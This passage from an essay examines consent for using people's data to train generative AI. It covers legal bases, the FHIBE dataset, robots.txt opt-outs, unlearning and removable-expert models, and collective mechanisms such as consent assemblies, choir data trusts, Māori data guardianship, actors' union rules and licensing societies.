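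Consent is necessary when no other legal basis applies. For sensitive data, such as health records or facial measurements used to identify someone, the law requires explicit consent or one of a few narrow exceptions. An ordinary portrait isn't sensitive data merely because it shows a face. The developer of a face generator may therefore not need consent from the people pictured, provided it meets the test for another legal basis.

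The photographer relies on copyright instead. In the EU, companies may mine any work they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has reserved this use "by machine-readable means" (Lawenda, 2026, *Who sets the consent signal?*). The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. UK law has no such exception for commercial mining, so a developer that copies the portrait there for a commercial model generally needs a licence. In both places, the photographer may be able to block a use of the portrait, or sell permission for it, without the celebrity ever hearing about it. If an agency or publisher signs a licence on behalf of its photographers, neither the photographer nor the celebrity has agreed to any specific use.

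### An image collection whose subjects all agreed

It is possible to ask everyone, at a price. Sony AI, a research arm of the Japanese electronics company, presented the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in *Introducing FHIBE* (2025). Developers use it to test whether their software recognises faces and bodies equally well across different groups of people. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, taken in 81 jurisdictions according to Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?*

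*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes how Sony obtained the permissions. Outside firms recruited adults, who had to answer two of three questions correctly on an English test because the project's documents were in English. Sony excluded residents of mainland China and of four American states, including Illinois and Texas, presumably because of local privacy laws. Before signing, participants learned that their pictures would be public and that strangers might use them for deepfakes, catfishing or political purposes. Everyone identifiable in a picture had to sign. Sony replaced bystanders with computer-generated background and dropped pictures when it couldn't validate consent.

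Even here, the record doesn't reliably establish who signed it. Sony didn't ask for documents such as driving licences, to protect participants' privacy (Sony AI, *The FHIBE Team*, 2025). Somebody could therefore have submitted pictures of other people, and Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that some pictures may come from the web. Sony searched for matching images online, but such searches don't catch everything.

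Participants earned at least the minimum hourly wage of the country they lived in. In the companion *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (2025), Hutiri and Hoag add that the recruiting firms had to document the hourly rate, the number of hours and how they had calculated both. Some participants submitted photographs they had taken years earlier, but the pay was for the work of taking part, not for the use of anyone's face.

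The right to withdraw is unusually thorough. Participants can ask Sony to delete some or all of their data for as long as the dataset is available, and they keep their pay if they do. Sony confirms the participant's identity, publishes a new version without the pictures, and emails every user telling them to delete the old one. Jinru Xue, an engineer on the project, worried that so many people would withdraw that the team would end up with nothing.

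Sony can't check its users' computers, so it relies on the contract they accepted. The consent form also warns that withdrawal won't affect software that others have already derived from the pictures. Tiffany Georgievski, a lawyer on the team, summed up the offer to participants as "You can take your data back." That is accurate for the files if everyone obeys the email, but not for what people learned from them.

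Collecting the images cost about $308,500, or $30 each. Quality control, legal services and the data platform added roughly $450,000, and neither figure includes the work of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers involved.

Generative models need far more pictures than that. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examines CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned pictures for training image models. That is over a million times as many pictures as FHIBE has, and at $30 each they would cost more than $380 billion. A developer could surely find a cheaper method than Sony's. At one cent each, the bill would be $128 million, which a large company could afford, but few people would read a consent form for that little money.

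FHIBE's participants didn't agree to blended outputs. The terms of use forbid training on the pictures, except for methods that detect or reduce bias. A face generator trained only on FHIBE might also reveal some participants, because the collection's size falls between those of the CelebA training sets that led to distorted copies and those that led to faces matching nobody. If only a few people agree to have their pictures used to train a model, each of them runs a greater risk of appearing in its outputs.

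### Refusals that nobody made

Most developers don't ask permission and leave it to people to object. The usual method is robots.txt, a text file that lists which parts of a website automated visitors, called crawlers, may fetch. A site can set rules for particular crawlers, such as GPTBot, which OpenAI runs, or CCBot, which collects pages for the public web archive Common Crawl. A newer convention, Content Signals, lets a site add a line to the same file permitting or forbidding AI training without naming any crawler.

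Lawenda looked for such signals on 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites in October 2026 and found that only 1.3 per cent opted out of AI training. The rate ranged from 0.7 per cent in Germany to 3.8 per cent in the Czech Republic. The Czech rate was high largely because of Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, whose template accounted for 78 per cent of the Czech opt-outs. Shoptet forbids training unless the shopkeeper changes the setting. Archived copies of 25 shops show the opt-out appearing on 23 of them between August and September 2026, so thousands of shops probably opted out within weeks without their owners doing anything.

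Few site owners opt out when they have to switch the setting on themselves. Only 0.19 per cent of live Squarespace sites use its opt-out setting, whereas companies that opt customers out by default cover 60 to 95 per cent of them. Lawenda calls opting out by default "delegated consent" and notes that courts have not settled whether a default counts as the rightholder's own decision.

The absence of a signal is just as hard to interpret. The owner of a Squarespace site who hasn't changed the setting may welcome AI training or may never have heard of it. Popular sites opt out 3.6 to 13 times as often as other sites, which could be because they have more to lose or because they employ someone who knows how to use robots.txt.

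These rates are probably a little too low, because the lists of websites came from Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt and therefore rarely records sites that block its crawler. Lawenda also drew a random sample from the complete register of Slovak domains, where 4.3 per cent of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.9 per cent on the Slovak list from Common Crawl. Even in the random sample, more than 95 per cent of reachable sites had no opt-out signal.

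The celebrity controls almost none of these files. Her portrait may be on a newspaper's site, a fan's blog and a poster shop's site, each with its own robots.txt. Forbidding training on her own homepage would not affect those copies.

### How far developers listen

Rightholders also object in other places that a crawler would have to check. Lee and colleagues estimate that 122 million of CommonPool's English examples carry a copyright notice in the caption, the picture or the data the camera stored with it. In a random sample, 11 per cent of pictures had watermarks. The researchers also read the terms of service of the 50 web domains that supplied the most pictures to a smaller version of the collection, and over 60 per cent of those pictures came from domains whose terms restrict scraping.

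The software that built CommonPool extracted the address of each picture file but not the address of the page where the picture appeared. Large websites often keep their pictures on the servers of a delivery company, which has its own robots.txt. A photographer can therefore forbid scraping on every page of a portfolio while the address in the dataset points to a server where that rule doesn't apply.

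Some crawlers don't read a site's robots.txt rules at all. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the robots.txt files at their own university and tracked 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and crawlers for AI search rarely checked the file. Logs from one university aren't enough to establish what each developer does elsewhere, and a search crawler doesn't necessarily collect training data. Still, these bots identified themselves, and anonymous scrapers have even less reason to comply.

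Even if crawlers obeyed the opt-out line in a website's text file, the rule would still be blunt. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues that opting out of training forces people to choose between allowing every future use of a model and missing out on all of them, which is the scope problem again. Newer proposals allow somewhat finer choices. Content Signals treats training separately from the answers that AI systems give, and AI Preferences can also apply to a single page or work rather than a whole site. Another standard, Really Simple Licensing, lets websites state the terms on which crawlers may license their content. RSL Collective's *Written evidence (AIC0023)* presents it to the UK Parliament as an alternative to "blanket opt-outs". None of these describe what the outputs are for, so the photographer couldn't use them to permit, for example, voice-overs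 for museums but forbid election advertisements.

### A register of people

In June 2026 the actress Cate Blanchett presented the Human Consent Registry at the European Parliament. People can use it to allow AI systems to use their name, image, voice, likeness and movement, allow this on certain terms, or prohibit it. The Next Web's *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool* (2026) compares the system to a traffic light. Registration is free, and at launch it was open to people in the United States and the EU, according to Dellinger (2026), in *Cate Blanchett Launches 'Human Consent Registry' to Help Protect Your Likeness*.

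The nonprofit behind the register, formerly RSL Media, is now called the Human Consent Foundation. Its *Protect Human Creativity* lists four steps. People verify their identity and declare their permissions, the foundation encodes the permissions in a form that software can read, and AI systems check the register before they use anything. Nothing compels developers to make their systems check it. Henning's *Cate Blanchett launches AI 'consent' tool in Parliament* reports that Blanchett acknowledged this and said that "every standard starts somewhere".

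This improves on robots.txt in one important way, because the celebrity would state her wishes once, under her own name, no matter where her pictures are. But it works better for imitation than for blending. According to heise online's *Hollywood heavyweights support new rights standard for AI systems*, the foundation's standard covers training, generation and imitation. A developer can obey a ban on imitation by refusing requests that mention the celebrity's name. Refusing those requests wouldn't affect a portrait that looks like nobody in particular, so to keep her pictures from contributing to such portraits, she has to prohibit training.

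To honour that, the developer would have to find her pictures among billions of files, most of which don't come with reliable names. Searching the captions for her name would miss every picture whose caption leaves it out. Face recognition would find more of them, but it would also pick up her lookalikes, for the same reason that it produced false matches between synthetic faces and real celebrities. The developer would also have to measure everybody's face to find the few people who had objected. Because those measurements would be used to identify people, in Europe they could well need explicit consent, even though the portraits themselves didn't.

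A register is much more likely to help a singer whose songs are available under her name, because music services keep lists of artists and recordings. It can do practically nothing for a person in the background of somebody's holiday photograph.

### Copies and releases

Deleting a picture from the web only keeps it out of later downloads. CommonPool contains links, so each user has to download the pictures. When Lee and colleagues tried 12.8 million of the links, 9.8 million worked. If the celebrity had taken her portrait down the week before, it wouldn't have been in their copy, but it would still have been in all the earlier copies. By July 2025, people had downloaded CommonPool more than two million times.

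Likewise, a refusal added to robots.txt in September doesn't apply to a copy that a crawler made in August. A careful developer would recheck the signals just before training and drop everything that has since become forbidden, which is possible only if it recorded where every file came from. Shops that use Shoptet would then be missing from the next model's training data, although they were in the last model's.

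Once the developer has published a model's parameters, a withdrawal also has to reach the companies that have built on them, and the developer may not know who those companies are.

### Taking data out of a finished model

The dependable way to remove her data is to delete the photographs and train the model again from the beginning. The new model can't contain anything of hers, provided the developer found every copy. But retraining takes a lot of computing. For *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on 512 specialised processors for three days, or about 37,000 hours of processor time. Nobody would do that for every withdrawal, but a developer could collect withdrawals and leave out everyone who had withdrawn when it trains its next model. The celebrity would have to wait for that model, and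 the old one would stay in use until then.

Unlearning is supposed to avoid the wait by changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. The simplest method, gradient ascent, uses the gradient for the unwanted examples to adjust the parameters in the direction that raises the error, the reverse of normal training. Another method, random labelling, keeps training the model but pairs each unwanted description with a random piece of music or picture to break the old association.

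*No Encore* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested both on MusicGen, a model that turns written descriptions into music. Its developers had trained it on 20,000 hours of licensed recordings. The researchers chose about 500 tracks from Pond5, one of the licensed libraries, as the music to forget. They used MusicCaps, a separate collection, to check whether the model could still make other music.

The main measure compares statistics of the generated music with those of real recordings. A higher number means the music sounds less like real recordings, so a successful method should raise the number for the Pond5 tracks and leave it unchanged for MusicCaps.

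| Distance from real recordings | Original model | Gradient ascent | Random labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pond5 tracks (to forget) | 3.334 | 3.866 | 3.875 |
| MusicCaps (to keep) | 4.905 | 9.458 | 9.933 |

Both methods did more or less the opposite. Music for the Pond5 descriptions became 16 per cent worse by this measure, while the distance for other music roughly doubled. The model also didn't clearly lose its ability to follow the Pond5 descriptions. After gradient ascent its music matched them as well as before, with a score of 0.351 compared with 0.349, and random labelling lowered the score only to 0.320. The researchers couldn't train the model for longer, because that ruined it. They conclude that existing methods don't work when applied directly to music generation.

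This preliminary study tested two rather crude methods on a small version of MusicGen, and better methods may do less damage. MusicCaps also wasn't part of the model's training data, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the model lost of the licensed music it was meant to retain.

The measure of success is a bigger problem for contributors. Kim and colleagues count the Pond5 tracks as forgotten if the model gets worse at similar music. But a model trained on 20,000 hours without those 500 tracks would presumably make that kind of music about as well as the original, because it would have learned it from everybody else. If unlearning means behaving as if the data had never been there, the correct result for a blended output is often almost no change. Testing for that requires a second model trained without the tracks, which the study didn't include. A developer who trained such a model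 for every withdrawal wouldn't need unlearning.

### Models with removable parts

FlexOlmo is an attempt to make removal easy by keeping data owners apart from the start. It is a mixture of experts, a language model whose layers each contain several interchangeable blocks of parameters, called experts. A small component called the router decides which experts process each token. In ordinary models of this kind, all experts train together on all the data. Shi and colleagues separated them:

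1. Train a language model on public text. The main version used a trillion tokens.
2. Give each data owner a copy. The owner adds a second expert, which starts as a duplicate of the public one, and trains it on private data. Everything inherited from the public model stays frozen. The owner also trains a list of numbers that tells the router what sort of text the new expert is good at.
3. Collect the experts and their lists, but not the data, and put them together in one model.
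4. For each token, let the router score all the experts and combine the outputs of the best four.

If $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the token on its way through a layer, $M_i(x)$ the output of expert $i$ and $w_i(x)$ the weight that the router gives it, the result is

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{best four}} w_i(x)\, M_i(x)$$

To withdraw, an owner has the developer delete one $M_i$ and its list. No other part of the model ever trained on that owner's data, so what remains is exactly the model that the developer would have built without it. (There is a small exception. In the best-performing version, the researchers also tuned the router on public texts that resembled each owner's data, and they used that data to select them. The developer would have to repeat this step after a withdrawal, which is cheap.)

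The researchers played all seven data owners themselves, using collections such as news articles, Reddit posts and academic papers. The combined model scored 52.4 on average over a large set of tests, up from 42.4 for the public model alone. When they removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and hardly changed otherwise. Keeping the data apart reduced performance. In a smaller comparison with four collections, FlexOlmo scored 47.8 and a model trained on everything together scored 51.5, though the latter used twice as much computation.

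An expert can also reproduce some of its training data. Shi and colleagues gave their models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and checked whether the models continued the text almost word for word. The public model, which was not trained on the collection, did so for 0.1 per cent of the documents. FlexOlmo did so for 0.7 per cent, and an ordinary model trained further on the same collection for 1.6 per cent. An owner who shares an expert therefore gives away a little of the text. Anyone who downloaded the model before the owner withdrew the expert still has a copy of it.

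The more serious limit for most contributors is that each expert's data belongs to a company or an archive with billions of words, and one Reddit user can't remove Reddit's expert. She could ask Reddit to retrain its expert without her posts, but that would take 50 billion tokens of training. This is much less than the trillion used for the public model, but still far too much for a single request.

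Each added expert accounts for about 4.3 billion of the complete model's 37 billion parameters, so giving each of 100,000 contributors a separate expert would take around 430 trillion. Much smaller experts would reduce that total, but one trained on twenty photographs would quite likely learn to copy them, as the networks trained on very small sets did. Models blend people's data because they train on it together, which is also why nobody can remove one person's contribution afterwards.

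### How to check a withdrawal

Suppose the developer tells the celebrity that it has trained a new model without her photographs. She generates a few portraits with the old and new models and sees no difference. She can't tell from this whether the developer retrained the model or did nothing, because the other photographs are enough to produce nearly the same faces without hers.

An author whose book the model had memorised is better off, because they can check whether the new model still reproduces long passages. If it does, something has gone wrong, although the words may have come from somebody else's copy. If the passages no longer appear, the author still can't be sure the book was removed, because the developer may have put a filter on the old model.

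Anyone with access to the probabilities a model computes can also compare its error on a person's work with its error on similar work it has never seen. An unusually low error suggests that the work was in the training data. The difference may be small for someone whose data blended in almost completely. Unlearning by gradient ascent can also leave a trace, because it raises the error on the works that someone wanted to remove. An unusually high error would then reveal that those works had been in the training data.

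Records are more useful than any of these tests. Before training, the developer could publish a fingerprint of every file, a short code that anyone can compute from the file, and the photographer could look for the portrait's code before and after the withdrawal. This finds only exact copies, because cropping or resizing a picture changes the code. An independent auditor with access to the files could also search for altered copies, and could check the training logs to confirm that the published list matches the files the developer used. FlexOlmo makes part of this easy, because after a withdrawal an auditor only has to confirm that one expert is missing and the others are unchanged.

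A FHIBE participant who asks whether her data is in the collection can expect a definite answer, because Sony keeps her name in a separate file and each main participant's pictures in their own folder. If developers had trained a face generator on those pictures with her permission, the same records would show that she was a contributor. They wouldn't show how much her six or so photographs affected the model, or whether they influenced a particular portrait.

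Removable parts, or experts, make influence easier to measure, because one can run the model with and without an expert and compare the results. But if an expert was trained on an entire news archive, this measures the effect of the whole archive, and a journalist with forty articles in it can't learn how much those articles influenced the results.

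## Collective decisions about shared data

Under Sony's rules for its FHIBE image dataset, a photograph of five friends needs signed consent from all five. Someone can collect the signatures at a paid shoot, but a developer who finds the picture on the web rarely knows who the five are. If four agree and one objects, it isn't clear whose answer should count.

Massey, Simperl and colleagues (2024), in *From co-generated data to generative AI*, would call the picture co-generated data, meaning data that people or organisations other than its holder helped to generate. Their case studies include Instagram, a map that volunteers draw together and BMW cars that belong to a rental company. The people involved have a complicated mix of rights under copyright, data protection and labour law, but Massey and colleagues found significant gaps in the rights of communities and collectives.

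### The case for deciding together

Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Clicks to Consensus* that people should often decide as a group whether to consent to data use, partly because one person's data reveals information about others. A DNA sample reveals facts about relatives who never provided one, and a doorbell camera films the delivery driver as well as the owner. This concern matters less for blended outputs than for most uses of data, because someone looking at a generated portrait learns nothing about a friend in the background of someone's training photograph.

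They also argue that the harms of data use often fall on whole groups, which applies fully to blended outputs. Galton's composites threatened Jews who had never sat for a photograph, and model output that mocks Shetland dialect affects everyone who speaks it. An individual's consent form doesn't cover these effects on the group.

Then there is bargaining power. One refusal changes almost nothing, as the experiments on separate training sets suggest, but a joint refusal can change a lot. Suppose again that a company makes a voice by averaging the lists of numbers that stand for fifty speakers. If a fraction $p$ of them leave, and the leavers' own average is $g$, the blended voice moves from $m$ to $m'$:

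$$m' - m = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(m - g)$$

For one speaker, the voice moves by two per cent, as before. For ten speakers, $p$ is 0.2 and the voice moves by 25 per cent of the distance between $m$ and $g$. But ten speakers picked at random have an average close to everyone's, so $m - g$ is small and the voice hardly changes. If the ten are the only Glaswegians, removing them leaves no Glaswegian speech in the average. A group therefore has the most power when its members resemble each other and nobody outside the group can replace them.

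Withdrawing data can hurt the group that withdraws it. A speech recogniser trained without Glaswegian speech, for example, will probably misunderstand Glaswegians. A group may therefore do better by threatening to withdraw its data than by actually withdrawing it. To negotiate, it needs a way to make decisions and someone to speak for it.

### An assembly chosen by lot

Kyi and colleagues propose consent assemblies, modelled on citizens' assemblies such as those Ireland held on abortion and same-sex marriage. Nobody has tried one. The proposal is a speculative design: the researchers imagined how an assembly might work, wrote two fictional scenarios and asked an expert on citizens' assemblies whether they were realistic. The procedure would go roughly like this:

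1. A regulator or company asks in writing for permission to use data for a particular purpose.
2. A neutral body, perhaps the national data protection authority, sends invitations to a random sample of the population. Citizens' assemblies typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people. From those who volunteer, a lottery picks between 30 and 200 who match the population in age, gender, income and so on, and perhaps in their attitudes to privacy.
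3. The members hear from the companies and from independent experts, and question them.
4. They deliberate, in small groups and all together. They decide about a purpose, such as training image generators, because a separate assembly for every company would be impractical.
5. They accept, refuse, or accept on conditions, for instance that only certain companies may have the data or that they must delete it after a fixed period. The organisers pass on only recommendations that at least 75 per cent of the members support.

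In the scenario about generative AI, a start-up offers several online platforms money for pictures that their users uploaded. The users agreed to "sharing data with third parties" without knowing that image generators were coming. Some have since deleted their accounts, and many of the pictures show people who never had one, so the platforms can't work out whom to ask. They request an assembly. The data protection authority recruits users and non-users, and holds an additional assembly of women and racialised people because of how AI systems have affected them. The assembly refuses because its members think that nobody's old agreement could cover a technology they didn't know about, which is the scope problem again. The start-up may later ask a new assembly about pictures that people uploaded after learning what image generators were.

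The researchers wrote the ending, so the refusal isn't evidence of what real people would decide. Kyi and colleagues cite better evidence that assemblies can agree on something, a study of citizens' assemblies in which 90 per cent of the proposed policies had the support of more than 70 per cent of members. But the scenarios don't cover an assembly in which 60 per cent want to consent and 40 per cent don't. Neither side would reach the threshold, so the outcome would depend on what companies may do without a recommendation.

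A company that is refused can also revise its request and take it to an assembly of new members. If each assembly independently had a 20 per cent chance of agreeing, a company that tried five times would have a 67 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The design would need a limit on repeated requests.

Random selection also often leaves out small groups. Shetland has about 23,000 of the UK's nearly 70 million people, so a random panel of 100 has roughly a 3 per cent chance of including a Shetlander. Organisers can reserve seats, but only for groups they have thought of. Kyi and colleagues also suggest separate assemblies for the people most affected, which would suit the dialect case much better.

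The assembly's decision would apply to everyone in the country, including the vast majority who were never invited. It would be a recommendation that regulators and companies would ideally follow, and they would have to explain why if they didn't. A person who disagreed could opt out individually. That safeguard is sensible but doesn't fit this scenario, because the platforms went to an assembly when they couldn't tell whose pictures they had, so they couldn't identify an objector's pictures to leave them out.

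Kyi and colleagues acknowledge that collective decisions may not meet the GDPR's requirement that consent be specific. As a compromise, they suggest that assemblies could set defaults, which individuals could accept or change. Defaults can have a large effect because so few people change them, as the Czech web shops show. An assembly that had heard the evidence would probably be a better choice to set them than a software company.

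### Fifteen choirs and their trustee

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) describes two longer-established forms of collective control. In a data trust, people state what they want from the use of their data and appoint a trustee to pursue it. British trust law obliges the trustee to act in their interest. In a data cooperative, the members own and run the organisation, usually with one vote each.

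The best-documented experiment of this kind for a generative model involves community choirs. The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst composed a songbook and travelled around the UK to record 15 choirs singing from it. With engineers at Stability AI and the French music research institute IRCAM, they used the recordings to train models that sing in choral voices. The resulting exhibition, *The Call*, opened at Serpentine, a public gallery in London, in autumn 2024.

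Ding, Jäger and colleagues (2024), in *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice*, describe how Serpentine set up what they call a trusted data intermediary to look after the recordings. It consisted of curators, lawyers and an independent data steward, who was the choirs' main contact. Legally, the intermediary is a company belonging to the gallery, and it has three powers:

- It can sign contracts and license the recordings to others.
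- It enforces an agreement in which the singers pool their rights as performers. The agreement covers permitted uses and users, data security, credit and pay.
- It can exercise data protection rights for solo singers who give it a mandate to do so. They need this more than the others because their voices are identifiable.

Serpentine's *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025) puts "trust" in quotation marks because the arrangement it describes is closer to a set of contracts than to a legal trust.

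The steward held video meetings and sent round a survey to find out what the singers wanted. Only 4 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model for the exhibition, but over 25 per cent were uncomfortable with other people training models on the same recordings. A simple choice to opt in or out would not have captured this difference. More singers wanted credit for their choir (over 92 per cent) than for themselves (34 per cent).

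The terms for further use came from an online poll in which singers could agree or disagree with short statements about possible users and uses. Software sorted the voters into three groups based on their votes. One group was fairly relaxed about sharing, while the other two opposed public release and commercial use. Even so, 90 per cent of voters agreed to share the recordings with users who comply with the licence terms. About 80 per cent were interested in non-commercial uses that credit the choirs and pass on the same terms. Ding and colleagues concluded that a standard Creative Commons licence with those conditions would suit the group if Serpentine releases the dataset, and planned to use this result in negotiations with the AI developers.

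Only 37 of the hundreds of singers who took part in the recordings voted, so ninety per cent of the vote is about 33 people. The voters may well have been the singers who cared most, which is a reason to listen to them, but not to treat the result as everyone's consent. The people who ran the project also wrote the evaluation. The gallery that commissioned the exhibition owns the company that represents the singers, so it would be on both sides of any dispute between the singers and the exhibition. An outside trustee would have been better placed to refuse something the gallery wanted.

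The way the choirs were recorded makes it hard for a singer to withdraw. The engineers used eight close microphones for soloists, four for the room and one that captures sound from all directions. If a soloist withdraws, Serpentine can delete the track from her own microphone, but the room microphones have picked her up too. A singer without a close microphone has no track of her own to delete. To remove either singer completely, Serpentine would have to drop every recording she sang on, which could be everything her choir contributed. Because the voices were blended in the room before anyone trained a model, each singer needed to be asked for consent before the recording.

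### Guardians of a language

Unlike a choir, a language community has no list of members. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes, and holds decades of recordings of native speakers. To develop software that could transcribe them, it ran a competition in 2018 in which about 2,500 people read sentences aloud. Within ten days it had about 300 hours of labelled speech, enough to start training a speech recogniser.

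Te Hiku decides case by case who may use the data, rather than putting the recordings online for anyone to use. Its licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, which roughly means guardianship, and Te Hiku regards itself as the data's guardian, not its owner. Users must respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to and pass the benefits back to Māori. Ordinary open licences let anyone who follows the terms use the data. Te Hiku was concerned that large foreign companies would profit most from that, since few Māori speakers have the means to build such systems themselves.

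The decisions therefore rest with a broadcaster that answers to the five iwi, and speakers take part by choosing to record for it. The licence binds whoever gets the data from Te Hiku. It doesn't stop other Māori speakers from recording themselves for a foreign company, and it doesn't give Te Hiku any say over Māori speech elsewhere, such as the web audio used to train OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper. OpenAI's paper on Whisper lists 1,381 hours of Māori, more than four times what the competition produced, though some of those hours may be mislabelled, as the developers found with Welsh.

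Te Hiku controls a collection that would be hard to replace, with careful transcripts and the trust of the people in it. This gives it bargaining power, and it built useful software for its own community without handing the data to anyone. Its authority over the language as a whole is much less clear. Māori speakers outside the five iwi never chose it to represent them, and some might want Whisper to transcribe their grandparents' speech as soon as possible, regardless of who makes it.

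### The actors' union and a generated actress

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA has the most detailed collective rules on blended performers. Its agreement with the film and television studios, the *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), calls them synthetic performers. Such a character clearly seems to be a human performer but isn't recognisable as any particular one, which is close to the definition of a blended output. The term applies only if no human supplies the voice and the production employs no actor in the role.

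A producer who wants to use a synthetic performer in place of an actor must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain over payment. The rule covers only human roles, since studios have long used software to create monsters and other nonhuman characters.

A separate rule covers prompts, the written instructions that a user gives to a generative model. If a producer uses two actresses' names to ask for a face with one's eyes and the other's mouth, and those features are recognisable in the result, the producer must get consent from each actress and negotiate with each. The producer does not need to discuss it further with the union. The rule exempts parody, commentary and some other uses that the American constitution protects.

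The contract thus treats recognisable ingredients as an individual matter and everything else as a collective one. This distinction is reasonable because an actress can judge how people use her eyes, but nobody can tell whose eyes an anonymous face has. However, the rule applies only when the prompt names both the actress and the feature, so a producer could easily avoid it by describing her eyes in detail without naming her. She would also have trouble proving a violation, because the producer has the prompt and she doesn't.

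Before the talks on the next contract, people expected the union to propose what they called a Tilly tax. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, a production using a synthetic performer would have paid a union fund the amount it would have paid an actor. That would have compensated actors for lost jobs, regardless of whose performances the model had learned from. The studios refused, saying they weren't using synthetic performers yet.

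The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out what the two sides agreed instead for the four years from July 2026. Studios accept a principle that strongly favours human performances. They don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film compared with both an actor and a digital replica of an actor, who would have to consent and be paid. If a studio breaks these rules, the union can go to arbitration and claim more than the actor's lost wages. The summary, which is only an excerpt, lists no change to the prompt rule.

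The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", and neither side can know how an arbitrator will read the phrase. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that the uncertainty would itself deter studios. He expects the process to take about a month, which producers would have to build into their schedules. That may well discourage routine use, but a delay is a weak deterrent if synthetic performers become much cheaper than actors.

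The tax took its name from Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated young woman whom the London studio Particle6 presents as an actress. In September 2025 SAG-AFTRA objected that Norwood was "not an actor" but a character made by a program trained on the work of countless professional performers (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood*). The union added that those performers had given no permission and received no pay (Pierrepont, 2026, *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy*). Eline van der Velden, who runs Particle6, says that Norwood creates work for people in Hollywood (CBS News, *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*). Writing as Norwood on the character's website, Particle6 describes an "awareness project" and asks for rules on consent, likeness and credit.

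Both sides could be right, since a generated actress may create jobs for writers and animators while relying on performers whom nobody asked. The union's complaint is about permission to use the performances, so it doesn't depend on whether Norwood resembles anyone.

The union's contract probably couldn't do much about Norwood's first film, *Misaligned*, which was still to come at the end of September 2026, according to KYMA's *AI-generated actress on film debut and Hollywood backlash* (2026). The contract binds only producers who have signed it, and Norwood plays an AI with "no real body", which may not count as a human role. SAG-AFTRA also explains in a member bulletin that a character with a live performer's voice isn't a synthetic performer, so hiring a voice actress would take Norwood out of these rules.

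Union members approved the 2026 contract with 91.42 per cent of the vote on a turnout of only 19.25 per cent, according to the journalist Se-kyung. So about 18 per cent of eligible voters voted yes and fewer than 2 per cent voted no, and the contract binds them all. A member who dislikes it can campaign for different leaders or a better contract next time. Leaving the union doesn't help much, because under American labour law the contract also covers non-members who work for the studios that signed it.

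The union didn't consent on its members' behalf to AI training. A studio that sells another company a licence to train a public, commercial model on the studio's films must notify the union in writing and, if the union asks, discuss the deal, including payment "if any". Neither the union nor the actors in those films can use this clause to stop the deal.

### Licensing societies and record labels

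Musicians and writers have worked through licensing societies for much longer. A radio station can't negotiate with every songwriter, so a society sells it one licence for a whole repertoire and passes the money on. Such licences could in principle cover AI training. They come in three forms, which differ mainly in what happens to people who don't want to take part:

| Type of licence | Works it covers | How an owner can refuse |
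|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Those whose owners have authorised the society | By not joining, or by withdrawing the authorisation |
| Extended | Members' works and, by law, similar works by non-members | By opting out |
| Compulsory | All works of a kind that the law specifies | Not at all, though the law usually entitles them to payment |

Voluntary licences have the strongest claim to be based on consent, provided the collecting society asks its members about AI separately. Somebody who joined in 1995 to collect radio royalties didn't agree, by joining, to let their music be used to train a music generator. Voluntary licences also leave out everyone who isn't a member, which is most people on the web.

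Extended licences, which come from the Nordic countries, legally allow a collecting society to license the work of non-members as well as members. In the EU, the society must represent a substantial share of the owners concerned, and the type of use must make it impractical to ask each owner individually. Training a large model arguably meets the second condition. But non-members are included unless they opt out, and many won't have heard of the society that is licensing their work. Spain's government drafted an extended licence for AI training in late 2024 and dropped it within months, after creators protested.

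Under a compulsory licence, legislators make the decision and replace consent with payment. An Indian government committee proposed one for AI training in December 2025. Developers would not have to find or ask anyone, and the licence might bring in more money than millions of separate refusals, though dividing that money is a difficult problem in itself. An author who objects to the technology itself would receive a payment she did not want.

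All three types of licence deal with copyright, so none of them gives the people in the pictures a say.

Like a collecting society, a record label can license thousands of recordings at once, but it answers to its shareholders and not to the musicians. In June 2026, artists' and managers' organisations from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand protested in an open letter, which Houghton (2026) summarises in *Global Artists Groups Demand Musicians Consent In AI Deals*. They complained that labels and publishers were telling artists already under contract that they would be opted in to AI uses unless they objected, and that new artists had to accept broad AI clauses to get a contract. They demanded an end to both practices and asked companies not to use anyone's work, voice or likeness without "meaningful consent, fair remuneration, and full transparency".

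The demand fits well with voluntary licences, but would rule out compulsory ones and probably extended ones too. It would also make a deal take more work and time, because a label would have to describe each purpose to each artist and wait for an answer. That is feasible for a label with a few thousand artists under contract, since it already knows who they are and where to send the money.

### Whether a majority can consent for an objector

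An actor who joins a union, or a singer who signs an agreement with Serpentine, accepts in advance that some decisions will go against her. A decision within the terms she accepted can bind her for much the same reason a contract can. The argument is weaker if she had no real alternative, as when an actor can't find work outside the union's contract, but she has still agreed to something.

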